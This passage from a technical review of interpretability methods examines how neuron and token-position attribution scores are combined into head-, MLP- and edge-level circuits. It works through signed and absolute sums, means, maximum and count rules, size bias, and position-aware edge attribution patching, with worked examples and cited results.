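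*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) reports a smaller shortfall. It tests medical language models by disabling attention heads and selected parts of the MLPs, first separately and then together. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806, or about 24%, below the sum of the separate effects. The differences in the other models were at most 0.36, and the paper doesn't interpret them because nobody has replicated them. It also warns against relying on ratios when the expected effect is small. In one model, the joint effect exceeded the sum by 68%, but this was only 0.122 above an expected 0.180.

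These experiments combined layers, heads, or heads with parts of MLPs, so they do not show how large the gap is for neurons within one head. The gap may be smaller there because the channels of a head's output enter the residual stream at the same point, so none can block or repair another's contribution as a later layer can. Later layers can still respond non-linearly to the channels' combined change.

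Mueller and colleagues raise the same issue for edges. They ranked edges by exact patching, one edge at a time, and tested circuits of many sizes. They measured error as the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, exact patching scored 0.02 and ordinary attribution patching scored 0.03. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, exact patching scored 0.49 and attribution patching scored 0.16, even though attribution patching only approximates exact patching.

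They suggest that effects measured one edge at a time may not reliably predict what happens when many edges are removed together. They also used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. A method that trains a mask over many edges at once scored 0.03 on the same Qwen task, which fits the first explanation, though it was not the best method overall. Either way, replacing estimates with exact single-unit effects does not guarantee a better circuit.

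### Large components collect more noise

In the running example, M has the largest absolute sum although none of its units scores above 0.6. To see how strong this size bias can be, suppose a node has $n$ fine units whose scores are pure noise, independent Gaussian values with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average size of one such score is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. The absolute sum therefore has the expected value

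$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i |s_i|\Big] = n\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

In the signed sum, most of the noise cancels. The total is again Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so its expected size is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big|\sum_i s_i\Big|\Big] = \sqrt{n}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}.$$

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels and an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, 48 times as many. If every unit has equal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the MLP's sum of absolute scores averages 48 times the head's, about $2{,}451\sigma$ against $51\sigma$. The expected size of its signed sum is only about seven times the head's ($\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$), or $44\sigma$ against $6.4\sigma$.

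Under the absolute sum, a head's channels would need an average absolute score of about $38\sigma$ for the head to match an MLP that contains only noise. Under the signed sum, an average of about $0.7\sigma$ is enough if all the channels have the same sign. Including more token positions multiplies the number of units in both nodes by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same.

Real scores are rarely independent, and even a weak correlation greatly increases the bias of the signed sum. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum is $n\sigma^2[1 + (n-1)\rho]$. With a correlation of 0.01, the MLP's signed sum is on average about 31 times the head's instead of seven. The ratio of the absolute sums stays at 48 because correlation does not change the average size of a single score.

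A large signed sum for an MLP may be correct, because it estimates the effect of replacing the whole MLP, which may well be larger than the effect of replacing one head. The absolute sum is harder to defend because every noisy unit increases it, even if replacing the whole MLP has no effect. One remedy is to rank heads and MLPs separately. Kramár and colleagues reported their results for MLP neurons and attention components separately because they expected effects of different sizes. But building a circuit that includes both types then requires deciding how many of each to keep.

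### Averages dilute strong scores

Dividing by the number of units removes the growth with $n$, but it penalises nodes whose effect comes from only a few units. Suppose head A has six more neurons, each with a score of zero at both positions. These twelve zeros leave A's signed sum at +1 and its absolute sum at 10, but its mean absolute score falls from 2.5 to $10/16 = 0.625$. A drops from first place to fourth, barely ahead of M. The top two are now B and D, and precision and recall both fall from 1 to 1/2.

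The head's computation has not changed. The same dilution is much stronger in an MLP with three important neurons among 3,072. Its mean score can be close to the background level even if each of those three neurons scores higher than any channel of any head.

The mean also has a size bias, in favour of small nodes. For pure noise, the mean over $n$ units has an expected value of $0.8\sigma$ whatever the value of $n$, but its standard deviation is about $0.6\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $0.075\sigma$ for a head and $0.011\sigma$ for an MLP. Among 144 noisy heads, the number in GPT-2 small, the highest mean would be about $1.0\sigma$, while the means of noisy MLPs would stay very close to $0.8\sigma$. An analyst who keeps the nodes with the highest means will therefore tend to keep mostly heads, even if neither type of node contains any signal.

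### Which errors cost precision and which cost recall

When the number of selected nodes is fixed, wrongly including one node often means leaving out a correct one. Selecting nodes by a score cut-off instead separates these two kinds of error.

Cancellation lowers the recall of the signed sum. A cut-off of 5 selects only B, so precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. Including A requires lowering the cut-off to 1, which also lets in C, because its weak scores all have the same sign and add up. Precision then falls to 2/3. False positives under this rule usually come from weak scores that share a sign and from the noise that large nodes accumulate.

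With the absolute sum, a node's fine scores cannot cancel each other out. At a cut-off of 7.5, it selects M, A and B, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/3. Its errors are mainly false positives, either large nodes with many weak scores or nodes like D, whose strong parts offset each other. Raising the cut-off does not help here, because M has the highest total and both reference heads would drop out first. Recall falls when large nodes push smaller ones below the cut-off or out of a fixed-size selection.

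Taking the mean lowers recall because zeros from inactive units dilute a node's score. With the twelve zeros included, any cut-off low enough to include A also includes C and D, so full recall comes with a precision of 1/2. The mean's false positives tend to be small nodes, where one or two moderate scores or chance noise can raise the average. In the original example, any cut-off between 1.75 and 2 gives perfect precision and recall, but only because A and B happen to have no inactive units.

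## What happens when the largest score, a count or a share of the total decides?

Sums use every fine score in a node. Other rules use only the strongest score, or first select fine units and then count how many each node contains. Positive and negative scores cannot cancel under these other rules, but a large node has many more chances to contain a high score by accident.

### The rules and their formulas

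Let $G$ be the set of fine units in a coarse node, $n$ the number of these units, and $s_i$ the score of unit $i$. The maximum rule gives the node its largest absolute score:

$$S_{\max}(G) = \max_{i \in G} |s_i|.$$

The any-member rule starts from a set $K$ of selected fine units, for instance all units whose absolute score is at least $t$. It includes a node if at least one of its units is in $K$, while the minimum-count rule requires $m$ of them:

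$$|K \cap G| \ge 1 \;\;\text{(any member)}, \qquad |K \cap G| \ge m \;\;\text{(minimum count)}.$$

One can also require a share of the node's units, $|K \cap G|/n \ge p$.

If the same cut-off $t$ applies to every unit, the any-member rule is the maximum rule with that cut-off, because a node contains a selected unit exactly when its largest absolute score is at least $t$. Similarly, the minimum-count rule compares the node's $m$-th largest absolute score with $t$.

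A mass threshold is another way of choosing $K$. The analyst sorts all absolute scores in the model from largest to smallest, $|s_{(1)}| \ge |s_{(2)}| \ge \dots$, and keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} |s_{(j)}| \;\ge\; q \sum_{j} |s_{j}|.$$

Here $q$ is the required share of the total, such as 50%. The result is still a set of fine units, so the analyst also needs an any-member or count rule to decide whether each node belongs in the circuit.

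In the running example, the rules start from these numbers:

| Coarse node | In the reference circuit? | Largest absolute score | Units selected at 50% of the mass | Units selected at 75% of the mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | yes | 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Head B | yes | 3 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Head C | no | 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Head D | no | 3.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| MLP M | no | 0.6 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

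The maximum rule ranks A and D highest, so keeping the top two nodes gives precision and recall of 1/2 each. M, which had the largest absolute sum, ranks last. The only ranking error is that D ranks above B, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The absolute scores add up to 41, so a 50% mass threshold requires a total of at least 20.5. The six largest scores (5, 4, 3.5, 3.5, 3 and 3) add up to 22 and belong to A, B and D. With the any-member rule, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. A 75% threshold requires at least 30.75, which takes 17 units, including five from M. The rule then selects all five nodes, and precision falls to 2/5, the same as for selecting the whole model.

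The order of the steps also matters. If the analyst sums absolute attributions within each node before applying the 50% threshold to the nodes, M (12) and A (10) total 22, which meets the threshold, so B drops out. A paper that reports keeping half of the attribution mass therefore needs to say whether it applied the threshold to neurons or to heads.

Requiring more than one selected unit doesn't necessarily help. At 75% of the mass, every node has at least two selected units, so a minimum of two has no effect. A minimum of three removes D, but also A, and leaves B, C and M (precision 1/3, recall 1/2). Requiring half of a node's units to be selected removes only M. A count doesn't reflect how far each score lies above the cut-off, so head C's four weak units count for more than the two strongest units in the model, which belong to A.

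Counts also produce ties. At 50% of the mass, A, B and D have two selected units each, so a top-two list depends on how the analyst breaks the tie. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that tie-breaking can affect a published comparison. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs, extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, and compared the ten top-scoring heads. The overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule and much lower when they broke them at random. A fixed rule such as "lowest index first" favours the same heads in both models, which may explain part of the agreement. Their models have 1,024 heads with 16 channels each, so counting selected channels would give each head one of only 17 possible values and make ties unavoidable.

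### Large nodes get more chances

Suppose each irrelevant neuron passes the cut-off with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. A node with $n$ irrelevant neurons stays out only if all of them fail, so the any-member rule includes it with probability

$$P(\text{enters}) = 1 - (1-\alpha)^n.$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$, the cut-off rejects 99% of irrelevant neurons but still admits an irrelevant head with 64 neurons 47% of the time, and an irrelevant MLP with 3,072 neurons practically always. In GPT-2 small, 118 of the 144 heads lie outside the reference IOI circuit, and the cut-off would admit about 56 of them. Even if it also admitted all 26 reference heads, precision would be only 0.32.

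The chance of falsely including a head depends on the assumption that its neurons pass independently. It would be 1% if they always passed or failed together, and 64% if no two ever passed together. Real heads probably lie somewhere between. The chance also depends on the number of parts. Gupta and colleagues counted a head as selected if a method had selected its query, key or value, so each head had only three chances, which gives 3% under the same assumptions.

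For ranking nodes, the maximum rule has a much weaker size bias than the absolute sum. If the scores are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median of the largest absolute score is about $2.6\sigma$ for a head with 64 neurons and $3.7\sigma$ for an MLP with 3,072. The MLP's value is only about 1.4 times the head's, whereas its absolute sum is 48 times as large. But this small difference has a large effect when a cut-off decides which nodes to include. With a cut-off of $3\sigma$, 16% of heads that contain only noise would be included, compared with more than 99.9% of such MLPs.

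A mass threshold makes the problem worse when most of the total is noise. For Gaussian scores, the units with an absolute score above a cut-off $t$ carry a share $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$ of the total absolute score. Reaching 50% of the mass therefore takes the 24% of units above $1.18\sigma$, and reaching 75% takes 45% of the units. With either setting, the any-member rule would include practically every head in a model with no signal. The threshold works better when a few units carry most of the total, as A, B and D do in the example at 50%.

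The maximum rule is also the most sensitive to a single bad estimate. One overestimated neuron is enough to add a whole head to the circuit, even if the other 63 scores are accurate. The minimum-count rule is less sensitive because it takes $m$ bad estimates to cause the same error.

### What the corrections cost in recall

One correction makes the cut-off stricter for larger nodes. To limit the chance of a false inclusion to $\beta$ for every node, each neuron may pass with probability

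$$\alpha_n = 1 - (1-\beta)^{1/n}.$$

For $\beta = 1\%$, the share of irrelevant neurons allowed to pass is about 0.016% in a head and 0.0003% in an MLP. With Gaussian noise, this raises the cut-off from $2.6\sigma$, where 1% of irrelevant neurons pass, to $3.8\sigma$ for heads and $4.7\sigma$ for MLPs.

Suppose a reference node depends on one neuron whose true score is $3.5\sigma$, measured with the same noise. That neuron passes the original cut-off 82% of the time, but it passes the corrected cut-off only 39% of the time if it belongs to a head and 13% if it belongs to an MLP. The correction protects precision but misses many nodes with a single moderately strong neuron, and it misses large nodes more often.

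Requiring a minimum count works better for nodes whose effect is spread over many neurons. With $\alpha = 1\%$, a noisy head has at least two selected neurons 13% of the time, at least three 2.6%, and at least four 0.4%. A minimum of four is therefore enough for heads, but almost every noisy MLP would meet it, because an MLP's 3,072 neurons produce about 31 false positives on average. An MLP needs a minimum of about 45 to keep its error rate below 1%.

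A fixed share doesn't solve this either. Four of 64 neurons is 6.25%, but the same share of an MLP is 192 neurons, far more than the 45 needed to account for noise. The minimum has to grow with the node's size, but less than proportionally. Any minimum above one excludes a node that works through a single neuron, unless other neurons in it pass the threshold by chance.

An analyst could avoid the Gaussian assumption by estimating the noise from the model itself. For example, shuffling the scores among all neurons many times shows how many selected neurons a node of a given size would contain by chance. This test still treats neurons as interchangeable, which is doubtful if scores in heads and MLPs typically differ in size.

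### A neuron-level circuit in Llama-3.2-1B

The any-member rule is nearly meaningless when the fine-grained circuit is large. Seth and colleagues found IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B at two resolutions with their library, CircuitKIT, removing 30% of the units each time. They used edge attribution patching, which applies the linear estimate to edges, with and without integrated gradients.

| Resolution | Method | Units kept | Faithfulness with the rest patched | Faithfulness with the rest set to zero |
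|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | single gradient | 371 of 528 | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| Heads and MLPs | integrated gradients | 371 of 528 | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| Neurons | single gradient | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 0.893 | −0.350 |
| Neurons | integrated gradients | 825,754 of 1,179,648 | 1.000 | 0.241 |

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference, and 0 means it does no better than the full model on the contrasting prompt. The negative value means the circuit on its own favoured the wrong name, with a logit difference of −0.57 compared with 1.69 for the full model. The integrated gradients circuits had a faithfulness of 1 under patching at both resolutions, but this is weak evidence for either circuit because each keeps 70% of the model's units. The results also come from only one task and one random seed.

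The total number of neurons is consistent with counting 2,048 coordinates per head, the width after the output matrix, rather than the head's 64 channels. If so, about 89% of the "neurons" are coordinates of head outputs, compared with 20% if only 64 were counted per head.

CircuitKIT doesn't always count this way. Seth and colleagues report a total of 43,008 neurons for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers of twelve heads with 128 channels each. They may have counted every head channel before the output matrix and no MLP neurons, or they may have scored 28 MLPs at the model's width of 1,536. Both counts equal 43,008, so we can't tell from the total which units they used.

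Counting each head at the wider point gives the any-member rule 32 times as many chances per head, although the 2,048 coordinates are not independent because they all derive from the same 64 numbers. If neurons were selected at random, the probability that even a head with only 64 neurons would have none selected is below $10^{-33}$.

Real selections may be less scattered, because low scores can cluster in unimportant heads. But the circuit leaves out only 353,894 neurons, enough to empty at most 172 heads of 2,048 neurons each. The any-member rule must therefore keep at least 340 of the 512 heads, and it would keep nearly all of them unless the omitted neurons are strongly concentrated. When 70% of all neurons are in the circuit, one selected neuron is almost no evidence that a head matters. It is more useful to test whether clearly more than 70% of the head's own neurons are selected.

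Converting the neuron set into whole heads also changes the circuit being scored for faithfulness. The neuron-level score of 0.241 was measured on a model with 30% of its neurons removed. If the any-member rule restores most of those neurons, the resulting list of heads will usually look much more faithful than the circuit the method found.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured a similar effect for edges. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They evaluated each circuit once with only the selected edges and once with all outgoing edges of any component that had at least one selected edge. The second method, an any-member rule, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It also hid differences between circuits, because the extra edges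 made poor selections look good.

### How the selected neurons are spread

The damage from the any-member rule depends on whether a method's selected neurons cluster in a few heads. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, give the counts for several methods in GPT-2 small. To compare the methods at the node level, they treat a component as pruned only if it has no connections left and count a head as part of the circuit only if its value stream survives.

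On IOI, DiscoGP, a method that prunes both connections and individual weights, keeps 1,895 of 9,216 attention neurons (21%). If one surviving neuron is enough to count a head as kept, it keeps 59 of 144 heads (41%). One head in layer 3 counts because of a single neuron, and four heads in layer 5 count because of 18 neurons between them. Requiring half of a head's 64 neurons to survive would leave at most 40 of the 59 heads. On a task about gendered pronouns, however, DiscoGP keeps 86% of both heads and neurons, so most of the retained heads are intact and the choice of rule makes little difference.

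The same problem arises one level lower, between weights and neurons. Haider and colleagues point out that a neuron remains active unless all its incoming weights are removed. If a method removed 99% of the weights at random, a neuron with 768 incoming weights would lose them all only 0.04% of the time. This may explain why DiscoGP prunes many individual weights but almost no MLP neurons on IOI.

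Haider and colleagues' own method avoids the conversion by training separate masks at each resolution simultaneously, to select which attention blocks, heads and neurons within heads to keep. Removing a head also removes all of its neurons. The sparsity penalty gives each resolution equal weight, so the many neurons do not outweigh the few heads. On IOI, the method keeps 34 heads and 1,421 attention neurons. It selects heads using their own masks, so these results cannot show which rule would have worked best on the neuron scores.

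### Tests of several rules on the same scores

Research on structured pruning, which shrinks models by removing whole groups of weights, has compared aggregation rules directly. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) groups weights that must be removed together, such as the slices of the query, key, value and output matrices that belong to one head. It estimates how much removing each weight would change the model's loss, usually by multiplying the weight by its gradient. It then combines the estimates by taking their sum, product or maximum over the matrices in the group, or by using only the last matrix, because removing that matrix erases everything the group computes.

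They tested all four on LLaMA-7B. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The unpruned model scores 12.6 on the first dataset. The last column averages the scores on the three classification tasks they report for this test.

| Rule | Perplexity on WikiText2 | Perplexity on PTB | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.1 | 164.3 | 46.3% |
| Maximum | 62.6 | 144.4 | 46.0% |
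| Product | 77.6 | 192.9 | 45.0% |
| Last matrix only | 130.0 | 170.9 | 47.3% |

The maximum gave the best perplexity, and the last matrix gave the best accuracy. Ma and colleagues chose the sum as a compromise. They describe the maximum as the worst rule for classification, but the product has the lowest average in their table. The accuracies differ by little more than two points, so the ranking on these tasks may not be reliable.

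The product has a more basic flaw in that inactive neurons and the metric's unit can change its ranking. In the running example, it ranks B (9) and A (5) first, which happens to recover the reference circuit, but adding one inactive neuron to A would reduce its product to zero. Changing the unit so that every score triples would multiply a head's product by $3^4$ and M's by $3^{20}$, moving M from near the bottom to first place.

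Later pruning papers differ on the rule. *MoreauPruner* (2024) leaves the choice among sum, product and maximum to the user, while *NIRVANA* (2025) sums the absolute scores of all weights attached to each hidden neuron.

We can learn little from these experiments about converting neuron scores into circuits. LLM-Pruner's maximum rule adds up the weight scores within each matrix, then takes the largest of a few totals. Every head has the same number of matrices, so none gets more chances at a high maximum than another. A pruned model also has to stay good at predicting text in general, whereas a circuit describes one behaviour.

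Even when pruning targets a single task, high accuracy after pruning is poor evidence that an importance score finds the correct circuit. Seth and colleagues used ten importance scores in turn to choose which 30% of the heads and MLPs to remove from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then measured accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores whose circuits were more faithful under patching tended to leave the pruned model less accurate (a rank correlation of −0.78). This result covers one model and one task, and they note that the relationship changes sign across tasks.

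Seth and colleagues compared six discovery methods with known IOI heads in GPT-2 small, but they scored whole heads and MLPs directly. Both versions of edge attribution patching in the table above placed nine of 15 known heads among their top 15 components. ACDC found only two, which Seth and colleagues attribute partly to converting its list of edges into a fixed number of nodes. A method based on contextual decomposition, which tracks the relevant part of each activation through the model, found none because 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs. Its circuit was still highly faithful under both tests.

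None of these studies applies the maximum, any-member, count and mass rules to the same neuron scores and checks the results against a known circuit. The InterpBench models would allow this test for whole heads and MLPs, since they are trained with a specified set of circuit components. One set of neuron scores per model would be enough to compare all the rules.

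## What is lost when token positions are merged?

The rules discussed so far pool a head's neurons and token positions in one step, but researchers often merge the positions first. The scoring software may do this automatically.

Most automatic methods assign each edge or head a single score or decision for the whole prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this standard practice and follow it in their Pythia experiments, where ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also uses one score per edge, computed by edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and keeps the top 2.5% or 5% of edges.

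One reason to merge positions is that it makes the graph smaller. Haklay and colleagues report that the graph for IOI prompts in GPT-2 small has about 593,000 edges on average when each component has a separate node at each position. The same kind of graph for Llama-3-8B has 25.7 million. The position-free graph of Conmy and colleagues for GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, 18 times fewer than the position-specific graph for that model.

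Researchers can avoid merging if every prompt follows the same template. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how language models make a verb agree with its subject. It tests each head only at the position where the model predicts the verb, and scores MLP neurons at the positions relevant to each analysis. This requires choosing the positions in advance.

### How merging changes a ranking

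Haklay and colleagues describe two ways merging positions can mislead. If an edge raises the metric at one position and lowers it at another, its scores cancel in a signed sum and the edge may drop out of the circuit, which they associate with low recall. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position, which they associate with low precision.

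They tested both effects on IOI in GPT-2 small, using edge attribution patching with three merging rules. The first sums absolute scores over positions and prompts. The second sums signed scores over positions within each prompt, then sums the absolute values of these totals over prompts. The third takes the largest absolute score at any position in each prompt, then sums these maxima over prompts. All three rules combine prompts by summing, so any difference between the rankings comes from how they merge positions.

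| Edges compared | Absolute sum vs. signed sum | Control | Absolute sum vs. maximum | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Each percentage is the share of one top list that is missing from the other. The controls apply the same rule to different subsets of the data, so they measure how much the list changes from sampling alone. In a graph of about 33,000 edges, the top 1% is about 330 edges. Switching from an absolute to a signed sum would replace about 56 of them, compared with about 13 when only the data change.

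These results show that the merging rule changes the ranking, but they do not show which ranking is better. Haklay and colleagues discuss recall and precision, but they compare the rules only with each other and evaluate their circuits by faithfulness, not by agreement with a known circuit. They could have roughly tested this agreement, because Wang and colleagues specified the token at which each group of IOI heads acts.

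Whether a merged ranking is wrong also depends on whether a circuit can include an edge at some positions and not others. Suppose one edge scores 10 at a single position and zero elsewhere, while another scores 2 at each of 15 positions. By the linear estimate, patching the second edge everywhere changes the metric by 30, three times as much as patching the first. Ranking the second edge first, as the signed sum does, is right if a circuit must include an edge at every position or not at all, but the first edge is the better choice if a circuit can include an edge at just one position. Similarly, an edge whose effects cancel across the prompt may belong in a position-specific circuit but not in a position-free one.

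### Scoring edges between positions

Ordinary edge attribution patching cannot simply keep the positions separate. It scores an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = (z_u^* - z_u)^{\mathsf{T}}\,\nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs on the original and contrasting prompts. The formula applies only when both components are at the same position. Attention also moves information between positions, so a position-specific circuit needs edges that connect different positions.

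Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), the method of Haklay and colleagues, adds these edges inside each attention head. A head at position $t$ uses its own query vector and the key and value vectors at positions up to $t$. To score the edge from one of these vectors, the method replaces only that vector and recomputes the head's output at $t$. It then multiplies the change in output by the gradient there:

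$$\hat{\Delta} = (z_{h,t}^* - z_{h,t})^{\mathsf{T}}\,\nabla_{z_{h,t}} M.$$

The calculation is simplest for a value vector. The head's output at position $t$ is a weighted sum of transformed value vectors, $z_{h,t} = W_O\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}v_j$, where $a_{tj}$ is the attention from position $t$ to position $j$. Replacing $v_j$ with $v_j^*$ changes the output by $a_{tj}W_O(v_j^* - v_j)$. The edge's score is therefore zero if $a_{tj} = 0$ or if the value vector at position $j$ is the same on both prompts.

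Replacing a key or query changes the attention weights, so PEAP recomputes them before applying the linear estimate to the rest of the model. Kramár and colleagues made a similar correction for single components in AtP\*. This correction helps when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, where the softmax is nearly flat and a purely linear estimate fails.

PEAP then builds the circuit backwards from the logits at the final position. At each step, it adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Finally, it removes nodes that have no path from the input. A high-scoring edge can therefore be left out of the circuit if no selected path connects it to the output.

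### Merging within spans of tokens

Position-specific scores are easy to combine across prompts if every prompt has the same length and structure. Otherwise, the sixth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into the same ordered list of labelled spans. In the Greater-Than task, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" can both fill the event span, even though "Black Plague" has more than one token.

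The schema defines a smaller graph with one position per span. An edge in this graph represents all the corresponding token-level edges in a prompt. Let $T_x(e)$ be this set for edge $e$ and prompt $x$, and let $s_x(j)$ be the score of token-level edge $j$ on that prompt. Over $n$ prompts, the score of edge $e$ is

$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j \in T_x(e)} s_x(j).$$

Both sums keep the signs, so scores can still cancel within a span and between prompts. If an edge scores +2 at one token of "Black Plague" and −2 at the next, it scores zero for that prompt. The schema only prevents scores from cancelling between different spans.

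Selecting an edge in the smaller graph also selects every token-level edge it represents. When Haklay and colleagues test the circuit on a prompt, an attention edge from a three-token span to a later four-token span becomes twelve edges, even if only one of them matters. This problem is smaller when important tokens have their own spans. The human-designed schema for indirect object identification (IOI) has nine spans, and in the example prompt only "to the store," and "gave a drink" contain more than one token, so the names remain separate.

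Name order also causes difficulty in IOI, because the right answer comes before the other name in some prompts and after it in others. A schema requires the same spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues treat the two orders as separate datasets. A single schema could cover both orders by putting the two names in one span, but this would mix the signals that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

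The Greater-Than results suggest that the choice of spans matters. A schema that a language model wrote from example prompts put all four digits of the starting year in one span, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. This separation makes sense because the task depends on the last two digits, the only ones that the contrasting prompt changes. For small circuits, the merged-year schema gave lower faithfulness than the human one.

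Haklay and colleagues then gave the language model a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. The resulting schema separated the digits as the human schema did, and the two did not differ significantly in faithfulness. The schemas may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is not a controlled test of merging the digits.

In their main evaluation, Haklay and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token. Position-specific circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that merge positions, both in GPT-2 small (on Greater-Than and IOI) and in Llama-3-8B (on IOI and a test of gender bias). On Greater-Than, they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges.

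Part of this saving may come from how one counts edges. A position-free circuit includes each selected edge at every position. If each position is counted separately, one selected edge counts as twelve in a twelve-token Greater-Than prompt. A position-specific circuit could then be much smaller even if both methods identified the same components as important. The results support keeping positions separate when the aim is a small, faithful circuit, but they do not show how often merging selects the wrong heads.

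### Less cancellation in Pythia

Bayat Makou and colleagues found less cancellation when they studied whether Pythia models use different circuits to copy common and rare words. Each prompt contains five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target token next, because the target followed those five tokens the first time.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built circuits that include or exclude each edge at all positions together, so the circuits could not show whether a model uses the same edge at different tokens for common and rare words. To check this, they computed a separate attribution score for each edge at each position, in 75 runs covering five models, five groups of prompts and three samples per group.

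The contrasting prompts replace only the repeated five tokens at the end. The first 17 of the 22 positions, including a start marker, are therefore identical in both prompts. Their activations are the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect and their scores are exactly zero. The model can still use a position that scores zero. For example, the target is one of these 17 tokens, and the model has to retrieve it from there.

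Adding the signed scores over positions kept 87–93% of the total absolute score. For a single edge, let $P$ be the total size of the scores with the more common sign and $N$ the total for the other sign. The share that survives is

$$R = \frac{P - N}{P + N} = 1 - \frac{2N}{P+N}.$$

Each unit of $N$ cancels one unit of $P$, so it removes two units from the total absolute score. If the loss across all edges is 7–13%, scores with the less common sign made up only about 3.5–6.5% of that total. In head A of the running example, the position totals are +5.5 and −4.5, so only 10% remains.

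Between 64% and 74% of the absolute score was at the last position, where the model predicts the target. This limits cancellation but only partly explains why so little occurred. If the scores at all other positions had the opposite sign, a signed sum would keep 28% of the absolute score when 64% is at the last position, and 48% when 74% is. The observed shares were much higher, so an edge's scores at different positions must mostly have had the same sign.

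Common and rare words used similar but not identical positions. For edges found in two circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared how the absolute attribution score was spread over the five changed positions. The spread differed by only one to two percentage points more between frequency groups than between samples from the same group, though this difference was statistically clear in all five models. But they compared attribution scores and did not rerun circuit discovery with a separate decision for each position, so the results cannot show whether the difference affects what the circuits do.

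### Why the two results may differ

The 17.1% and the 7–13% are different quantities. Haklay and colleagues counted how many top edges changed, while Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much of the total score disappeared. If every edge loses 10% of its score, the ranking stays the same. But even a small total loss can change many of the top edges if it affects edges near the cut-off.

Suppose a top list contains 20 edges with a score of 100 and 80 edges with a score of 10. If the scores of 17 of the weaker edges cancel completely, the total score falls from 2,800 to 2,630, or about 6%. But 17% of the list changes if edges just below the cut-off take their places, so both results could be true of the same model and task.

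The two studies may also have combined prompts at different stages. Haklay and colleagues merged positions within each prompt before combining the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe one score per edge and position, which suggests that they combined the prompts first. If an edge scores +3 and −3 at two positions on one prompt, and −3 and +3 on another, its average score is zero at both positions, so nothing is left to cancel when the positions are added. The measured cancellation between positions would then be smaller than on individual prompts.

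Differences between the tasks could also matter. In Haklay and colleagues' IOI experiment, the contrasting prompts change all three names, including one near the beginning, so activations can differ at almost every later position. In the copying task, only the last five positions can have non-zero scores. IOI tokens also have different roles, such as the repeated name and the final word before the prediction, which may give an edge more chances to have opposite effects at different positions.

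The effect of the models and scoring methods is harder to judge. The IOI test used GPT-2 small and a single gradient, while the copying test used Pythia and averaged gradients over ten steps. Model size does not seem to make a large difference within Pythia, where the surviving share stayed between 87% and 93% although the largest model has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. There is no similar evidence about the model family or the number of gradient steps.

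The task and the quantity measured seem the most likely explanations, but nobody has reported both measures for the same model and task. A simple first step would be to count how many top edges change in the Pythia data, because the position-specific scores already exist.

### The order of merging

When an analyst merges both neurons and positions, the order matters if absolute values come between the two steps. Let $s_{ip}$ be the score of neuron $i$ at position $p$. Merging positions first and then taking absolute values over neurons gives

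$$S_{\text{positions first}} = \sum_i \Big|\sum_p s_{ip}\Big|.$$

Merging neurons first and then taking absolute values over positions gives

$$S_{\text{neurons first}} = \sum_p \Big|\sum_i s_{ip}\Big|.$$

The four heads in the running example show how large the difference can be:

| Head | In the reference circuit? | Neuron totals | Positions merged first | Position totals | Neurons merged first |
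|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +1, 0 | 1 | +5.5, −4.5 | 10 |
| B | yes | +6, +2 | 8 | +4, +4 | 8 |
| C | no | +2, +2 | 4 | +2, +2 | 4 |
| D | no | +3.5, −3.5 | 7 | 0, 0 | 0 |

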